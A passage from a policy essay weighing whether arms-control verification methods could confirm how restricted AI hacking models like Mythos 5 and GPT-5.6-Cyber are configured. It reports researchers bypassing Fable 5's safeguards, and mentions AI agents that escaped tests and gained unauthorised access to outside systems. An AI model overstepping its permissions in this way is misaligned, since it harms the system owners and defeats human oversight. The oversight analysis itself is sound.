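Podvig also observes that on-site inspections "rarely, if ever, uncover direct violations". Violators usually give themselves away by refusing to cooperate, so inspections are mainly useful for letting an honest party show that it is complying. A 2025 UNIDIR study by Patton and Podvig takes this further. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a page on the independent research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, summarises their idea that a state could set up its own detailed protocol, using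 open data and perhaps inviting independent observers, without waiting for a treaty. An AI company could set up a similar protocol for itself.

### Who gets the restricted models

AI companies control the user because they cannot separate a model's hacking skill from the rest of the model and lock it away. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, only its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software, could use it for security work. Access has widened since. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers, which apply to Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and some of the company's other models.

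Defense Access is for people who investigate attacks and repair flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access covers exploit development and authorised break-ins, and allows an organisation up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

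An individual applicant must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds both. A company also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and a red team needs evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. By default, customers may work only on their own systems. Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

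Much of the rest concerns stolen accounts, since checking a passport at sign-up doesn't establish who is using the account later. Customers with Defense Access must replace their programs' access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, long-lived keys will not be allowed. Red teams must also have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

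OpenAI sets similar conditions but has published less detail. It controls both Daybreak tiers, Blue for its general models and Red for its Cyber models, through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Since September it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts.

"Attest" has a much weaker meaning here than for chips. A customer attests to its background checks by declaring that it carries them out, without a machine-generated signature to back this up. None of the published conditions is as strict as the two-person rule. The closest is that Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

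Anthropic restricts access further for customers who need only the results. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer the model directly, so products such as Claude Security don't give customers direct access to the model. This is stricter than nuclear sharing, in which the United States would eventually hand the bomb to the allied crew.

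### What the records could show an inspector

Both companies watch for misuse that shows up only across many requests, so somebody has to keep the requests. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all traffic for 30 days, log any human access to it, and then delete it in almost all cases. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30 days is still the default minimum for every version up to 5.2.

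These records would be valuable to an inspector, if the company opened them.

| Condition | What an inspector could check | What would rest on somebody's word |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documents and company registrations | That the approved person is the one using the account |
| Approved use | Whether retained requests fit the stated purpose | That the customer had permission to attack the target |
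| Account security | Key lifetimes and numbers of users | Background checks and controls inside the customer's company |
| Monitoring | Flags, and what the company did about them | That the monitoring covered every account |
| Retention | About the last 30 days of traffic | Nearly everything older, and that the log is complete |

With thirty-day retention, an inspector who came every three months would find only about a third of the period's traffic, plus whatever the company had kept for an investigation. The inspector could use a daily hash of the log to check that a surviving record was genuine, but not to recover a deleted one.

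The companies are also moving to let customers keep the records, because banks, hospitals and law firms objected to leaving confidential material with an AI company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems look for misuse and send their warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until this system is ready, some customers can use the models with no data retention, and they can keep this exemption within the Cyber Verification Program.

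OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a comparable system in which OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI can still act on that signal, for instance by closing an account.

This is a sensible answer to customers' worry that the AI company might read their secrets, but it makes an outside inspector's job harder. To examine what happened in a restricted configuration, the inspector would have to approach each customer separately, and a customer who was breaking the rules would hold both the evidence and the warning about it.

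It also matters who controls the company. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two firms now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. The American government takes part in Anthropic's most sensitive decisions and is itself a user. GovCon Wire, citing Nextgov/FCW, reports that parts of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, had access to Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. Identity checks may keep criminals away from Mythos, but they would not reassure a Chinese inspector worried about the American government, just as American custody of the B61 does not restrain that government.

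### The suspension of June 2026

The American government had trouble treating Fable and Mythos separately. On 12 June, three days after their release, it used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

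Anthropic later explained that the cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reproduced the report's findings with much weaker models. It trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Testers from the Commerce Department examined the old and new safeguards.

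The government eased its controls on Mythos 5 first. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department letter of 26 June let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use the model again, but did not mention any change for Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

So for several days some customers could use the version without cyber safeguards, while nobody could use the version with them. This makes sense if officials were relying on who the users were rather than on how the model was configured. They had a short list of approved Mythos customers, but if Fable's safeguards could fail, any of its many users might get something closer to Mythos. Anthropic says the original letter gave no details of the security concern, so this is an inference from the order of events. The initial ban on both models resembles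 the SALT II rule for bombers that nobody could tell apart.

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was a poor reason to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It has a point, because no developer can promise safeguards that never fail. But if the safeguards are the only difference between an ordinary model and a restricted one, a bypass weakens that distinction, and officials had to judge within days by how much.

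The episode also shows how much a rule about users depends on knowing who they are. The identity checks for today's restricted tiers would help, but not completely, because Anthropic accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, and a licence often doesn't show nationality.

### Custody of something that can be copied

As long as a model runs only on the developer's computers, access control serves much of the same purpose as custody of the B61. The customer sends requests but never receives the weights, and the developer can end access at any time. In June Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer at once, which took less time than collecting 100 bombs from six air bases would.

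When the United States withdraws a bomb from an ally's base, the ally can no longer use it, but a customer whose account Anthropic closes can still use an exploit that Mythos has already written, at least until someone repairs the flaw. Controlling the user also assumes that the model does only what the user wants. A B61 cannot act on its own, whereas Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, a problem that vetting customers more carefully does little to address.

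The weights need different protection in the two AI cases. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so Anthropic has to guard the public product as strictly as the restricted one. A thief who copied Fable's weights could run them without the classifiers and account checks. OpenAI could keep the altered weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber on fewer machines and guard them more closely. The benefit would be limited because the general model, Sol, already has much of the same skill, and someone who stole Sol could train away its refusals.

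Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or a thief copies them, people running those copies have no account for the developer to close and send it no traffic to retain. Inspectors also could not search for the file as they searched for bombs at Menzingen, because it gives off no radiation, needs no fenced storage site, and looks like any other encrypted data when encrypted. Counting the bombs in a vault reveals whether one is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer's records could all be in order while someone else was already running the model.

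## Does the comparison hold? The argument premise by premise

An undeclared copy of a model's weights would defeat an inspection modelled on those for bombers, but it would do so at only one step. Set out in full, the argument for applying the methods of arms control to AI models has five premises:

1. The restricted role depends on identifiable parts beyond the shared platform.
2. An inspector can observe those parts, or a reliable sign of them.
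3. Restoring the role takes longer than detecting the restoration and responding to it.
4. The declaration covers every copy.
5. The check does not expose secrets that the inspected party will refuse to reveal.

If all five premises are true, an inspector can verify the configured role. Separate, observable parts are enough to establish the role of one aircraft or model on one day. The finding lasts only if changing the role takes time, and it applies to a whole fleet only if the declaration is complete. The owner also has to agree to the check, which depends on what else the check would reveal.

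Nobody seems to have published this argument about dual-capable aircraft and AI models, so it is a reconstruction, but there are related comparisons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies, including aircraft and cyber weapons. It asks how states tell military uses from civilian ones, so applying its theory to nuclear and conventional aircraft stretches it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the history of nuclear arms control to think about an American-Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs. That agreement would cover how much computing power a country uses for training, but not how anyone configures the finished model.

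### Separate parts

The Mirage pair satisfies the first premise, though perhaps only just. The N needed fittings, wiring, controls and software for its missile, and the D lacked at least some of these. If the forum story about the red switch is true, the D mainly lacked the software. The B-52H satisfies the premise more clearly, because its nuclear role depends on a switch and connectors that mechanics can remove.

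Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fit this premise surprisingly well. Their weights are the same, so the difference between them must be in the classifiers, routing and permissions around the model, which engineers can list and hash.

But those parts control access to the hacking ability, which stays in the shared weights. A Mirage 2000D cannot fire a missile it has no software for, whatever the pilot tries, whereas the UK AI Security Institute got Fable to answer hacking questions within hours. The best reply is that the classifiers still determine most of what a user gets, since even Anthropic's automated attacker seldom got past them. An inspector could therefore confirm that the safeguards are on, which is a weaker finding than that the service cannot hack, but a true one. The inspector could report separately how well the safeguards resist attack.

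With GPT-5.6-Cyber the premise mostly fails, because OpenAI changed the platform itself. An inspector could point to an add-on file, but not after someone has merged it into the main weights. Even if $\Delta W$ counts as an identifiable part, identifying it would show the inspector only that the weights changed, not what role the model was configured for.

### Observable signs

Vaynman and Volpe use *distinguishability* to mean how easily a technology's two uses can be told apart. They judge it by the technology's physical properties, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. They rate aircraft as highly distinguishable, which makes sense for military and civilian aircraft, because a strike aircraft looks very different from an airliner. The rating would be much lower for nuclear and conventional Mirages, because the N and the D share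 a shape, Dassault developed one from the other, and both flew in the same nuclear exercises.

Inspecting the aircraft in the hangar would probably have worked better than using a satellite, though nobody tried it. Inspection also has limits. Russian inspectors who examined the B-52H could see that parts were missing but couldn't confirm what those parts had done.

Vaynman and Volpe expect any sign of a military AI system's purpose to be in its code, where an inspector would need deep access to find it. Fable and Mythos fit this expectation, because the only reliable signs of their purpose are hashes, signatures and re-run requests that cover the whole service, and the developer has to help produce all of them.

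The difficulty may not be permanent, because technologies can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

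AI developers could deliberately create such a difference, much as the US Air Force did with strakelets. They could run restricted configurations only on separate machines with their own signing keys. This would be a label, but a useful one if inspectors could check its accuracy.

Space technology, by contrast, became more ambiguous. Early satellites had obvious purposes, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union frequently asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States replied that it would not use the Shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to verify this. General AI models seem to be developing more like the Shuttle, as the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

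Unlike with Fable and Mythos, a hash immediately reveals the change in a fine-tuned model. The purpose of the change is much harder to establish, and even the best auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested missed many harmful fine-tunes.

### Autonomous weapons, where only the software differs

The closest precedent is a debate about armed drones. Many people want to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, but allow drones under human control. A drone that can already find and track targets may need only one more permission to attack them on its own. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) compare this conversion to "throwing a (software) switch" in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no such option, and they expect states to find even the attempt far too intrusive.

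Their solution is to check each attack instead:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control console saves a record of the preceding moments. It could include what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.
2. A recorder with a published design, which they call a "glass box", calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time.
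3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which also logs when the weapon fires.
4. International inspectors collect the hashes on periodic visits. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the state produces the record and the inspectors compare it with the hash. The order must have come before the shot.

The inspectors learn whether a human ordered a particular attack, but not whether the drone *could* attack by itself. They see military details only when there is a dispute. Vaynman and Volpe similarly advise regulating behaviour rather than capabilities for technologies like AI. They acknowledge that, under this approach, a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

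Daily hashes of an AI company's log could serve the same purpose for Fable and Mythos, though the method would be weaker. A drone strike leaves wreckage and a victim who can demand the record, while the victim of a break-in may not know that an AI model was involved, let alone which company's. Gubrud and Altmann also propose registering every remotely operated weapon, which is much easier than registering every copy of a file.

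In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann have a reasonable answer to the charge that such a system is easy to evade. They argue that it only has to make cheating too risky to be worth an uncertain military benefit. They would add routine inspections and national intelligence to the records, and they point out that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing, which is hard to hide. The testing argument does not carry over well to AI models, because companies openly build and test hacking skill as part of ordinary programming skill.

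In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) looks for a way to inspect the software after all. Inspectors would open only the subsystems that matter, called *verification zones*, such as the part of a drone that releases weapons. They would read the code there and trace where its instructions come from. Everything else would stay closed in *quarantine zones*, which inspectors would assume contain AI. If an instruction to fire could come from a quarantine zone, the drone would fail the inspection.

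This method would suit Fable fairly well. The routing program and the permissions could be the verification zone, and Anthropic could keep the weights closed. However, Fable's probe reads numbers from inside the running model, so the border between the zones would fall in the middle of the calculation. The method doesn't work for GPT-5.6-Cyber, because the decisive change is in the weights, which OpenAI would want to quarantine. Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips as a quick first check, but that doesn't help when both configurations run on the same chips.

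None of these proposals seems to be part of any treaty. Still, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats verification of software-based weapons as difficult but possible, as long as states are clear about which uses they have banned.

### Time to detect and respond

Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defense, that verification should detect a significant violation in time for an effective response. This is the condition $t_R > t_D + t_A$. The B-52H probably met this condition for a large reconversion while inspections lasted, and probably doesn't now. There is no figure for the Mirage 2000D. France had the Mirage 2000N's drawings and spare parts, so it would presumably have needed less time than India did, but would still have had to do a good deal of work in the hangar.

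Fable's role changes when somebody changes a setting. Mittelsteadt warns that inspecting software gives certainty "only in the very short term", because the owner can alter the code as soon as the inspectors leave.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, have a mathematical model that shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a state might secretly try to acquire a forbidden capability. Let $\lambda$ be its chance of succeeding in a given period, and $\tau$ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Trying costs $k$ and success brings a gain of $G$. The agreement saves the two sides $S$ in total, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state complies if

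$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k.$$

On the left is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, because the other side finds out either during the attempt or when it succeeds. On the right is the expected profit from cheating. The detection rate therefore has to be at least

$$\tau \ge \frac{\lambda(G-S)-k}{(1-\lambda)S}.$$

With invented values of $S = 10$, $G = 30$ and $k = 0.5$, the other side needs to detect 17 per cent of attempts if the cheat has a 10 per cent chance of success per period. It needs to detect 44 per cent if that chance is 20 per cent, and 79 per cent if it is 30 per cent. If the chance is above 35 per cent, even perfect detection is not enough.

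Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short enough to keep $\lambda$ small, so the other side can react before much has happened. This assumption fails if a developer can lift a safeguard in one step. They also assume that success becomes public at once, but a developer who has quietly lifted a safeguard has no reason to tell anyone.

Two arguments still favour checking. First, Coe and Vaynman themselves argue that an agreement does not let the other side cheat any faster than it could have without one, so a state that keeps up its own defences loses little by signing. Second, lifting a safeguard is not yet an attack. If chips signed a fresh statement every few minutes, inspectors might notice the change while the model was still working on its first exploit. They would then need some way to stop it, which a rival government usually lacks.

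Fine-tuning takes longer than changing a setting, but a developer who gives up a fine-tuned model can keep a copy of its weights and restore the role by loading the file. Inspectors could watch the developer delete one copy without knowing whether others remain.

### Undeclared copies

Both kinds of aircraft satisfy the fourth premise, because an extra Mirage or B-52H would be hard to explain. Neither AI case satisfies it.

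Nuclear inspectors have had this problem before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the facilities that countries had declared, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. But the study adds that in every case, the country abandoned its weapons programme or others discovered it before the country had a bomb.

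That outcome depended on the years it takes to produce nuclear material and turn it into a weapon. Someone with a copied AI model and enough chips can run the model the same day. Tracking the chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose, is the best available answer, but it could easily miss an operation as small as running one hacking model.

### Secrets the check would expose

Coe and Vaynman's main point is that whatever reveals a state's cheating can also reveal its weaknesses, which the inspecting state might exploit. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter one side from cheating, but not so much that the other would rather use what it has learned than keep to the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness satisfies both conditions.

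They find this problem behind several failures. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s, although it had little left to hide, because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust Germany without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage.

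How much an inspection gives away depends on what else is in the same place. Vaynman and Volpe call this *integration*, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use a technology. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors in a reactor learn little about a country's tanks. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

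Vaynman and Volpe say that technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used fall into a "dead zone". They place five technologies in it, including cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology. States have reached an arms control agreement on only one of the five, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A limit on AI for offensive hacking would involve both AI and cyber weapons, which are already there.

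Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI models than it was to inspecting the B-52H. The United States refused to let Russians examine the B-52H's circuits, though the secrets concerned only one type of bomber. The weights of Fable and Mythos contain most of what Anthropic has to sell and some of what the American government uses.

Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to solve this problem. Daley calls the goal *filterability*: the inspected party can check that a monitoring system passes on the fact of compliance and nothing else. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it still conjecture that this would work between hostile states. Even a series of bare confirmations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems might infer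 from the data it hands over today.

Daley expects these difficulties to reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then demand closer inspection, and the fear of spying grows.

The prospects for Fable and Mythos are somewhat better than this suggests, because inspectors would only need to confirm which classifiers are running, and Anthropic could prove that without showing the main weights. It would still have to protect the classifiers, since anyone who knew exactly what they block could look for ways around them. A fine-tuned model is much harder to verify. To learn what the training was for, inspectors need the training data or the weights from before and after it, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

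### Rival states, regulators and customers

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on seismology. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

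A rival state needs the most proof because it has to allow for deception by a government that controls the buildings and perhaps the company, and it cannot order anyone to give it access. It needs all five premises, or something close to them, to hold.

A customer needs very little verification. A security firm that pays for Mythos wants to know that its requests aren't going to a weaker model, and it can check by sending some. It doesn't care about undeclared copies. If the service changes next month, the firm can test it again, and if it finds a weaker model, the likely remedy is a refund.

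A regulator with legal powers is somewhere in between, and the European Commission is now finding out where. Since August 2026, its AI Office has had enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. This came after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

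By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), formal investigations could open this month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

These powers weaken the premise about secrets most. The United States could refuse to let Russians test a circuit without penalty, but a company that refuses the Commission risks being fined or losing its European business. Timing also matters less, because a regulator can punish a violation months later. It can begin with incomplete evidence and ask for more, whereas a government that accuses a rival on weak evidence may wreck the agreement.

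The legal powers also have a disputed limit. The incidents happened during the companies' own tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such tests, and some argue that its research exemption covers them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first real test of the rules.

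If those lawyers are right, the Commission could verify the configuration that Anthropic sells in Europe but not the ones it runs internally. The internal ones include "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which are the company's closest equivalent to an armed aircraft. A declaration could then be legally complete and still leave out the most dangerous configurations.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the British government will seek an international agreement on AI before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out this principle, which Burnham hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency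 of the G20 in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims.

Governments could sign a general promise of human control without agreeing on any test for it. The independent checks would need a standard of proof, and the right standard depends on which countries join. Among countries that trust each other, a respected institute could examine a model and publish its opinion. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. If both joined, each check would also have to satisfy a rival, and the parties would face the same problems as with the B-52H. Gubrud and Altmann thought nobody could verify human control by reading a weapon's software, so incident reports may be the more practical part of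 the plan.

### Verdicts

The table judges each premise by the standard of a rival state.

| Premise | Mirage 2000N and 2000D | B-52H | Same weights, different safeguards | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The role depends on separate parts | Holds, though the main part may be software | Holds | Holds for access to the ability, but not for the ability itself | Mostly fails, except for an unmerged add-on file |
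| An inspector can observe them | Probably holds in the hangar, fails from a distance | Partly holds: the parts were visible, their function was not | Holds if the check covers the whole service | Holds for the change, mostly fails for its purpose |
| Restoring the role is slow enough | Probably holds, but no figures exist | Held against a large reconversion during inspections; now doubtful | Fails | Fails if the developer has kept a copy |
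| The declaration covers every copy | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The check protects secrets | Untested | Partly fails | Uncertain, but promising for classifiers and routing | Mostly fails |
| **So an inspector can verify the role** | Probably, with access to the aircraft | Partly, until inspections stopped | Only for declared services, at the moment of the check | No, only that the weights have changed |
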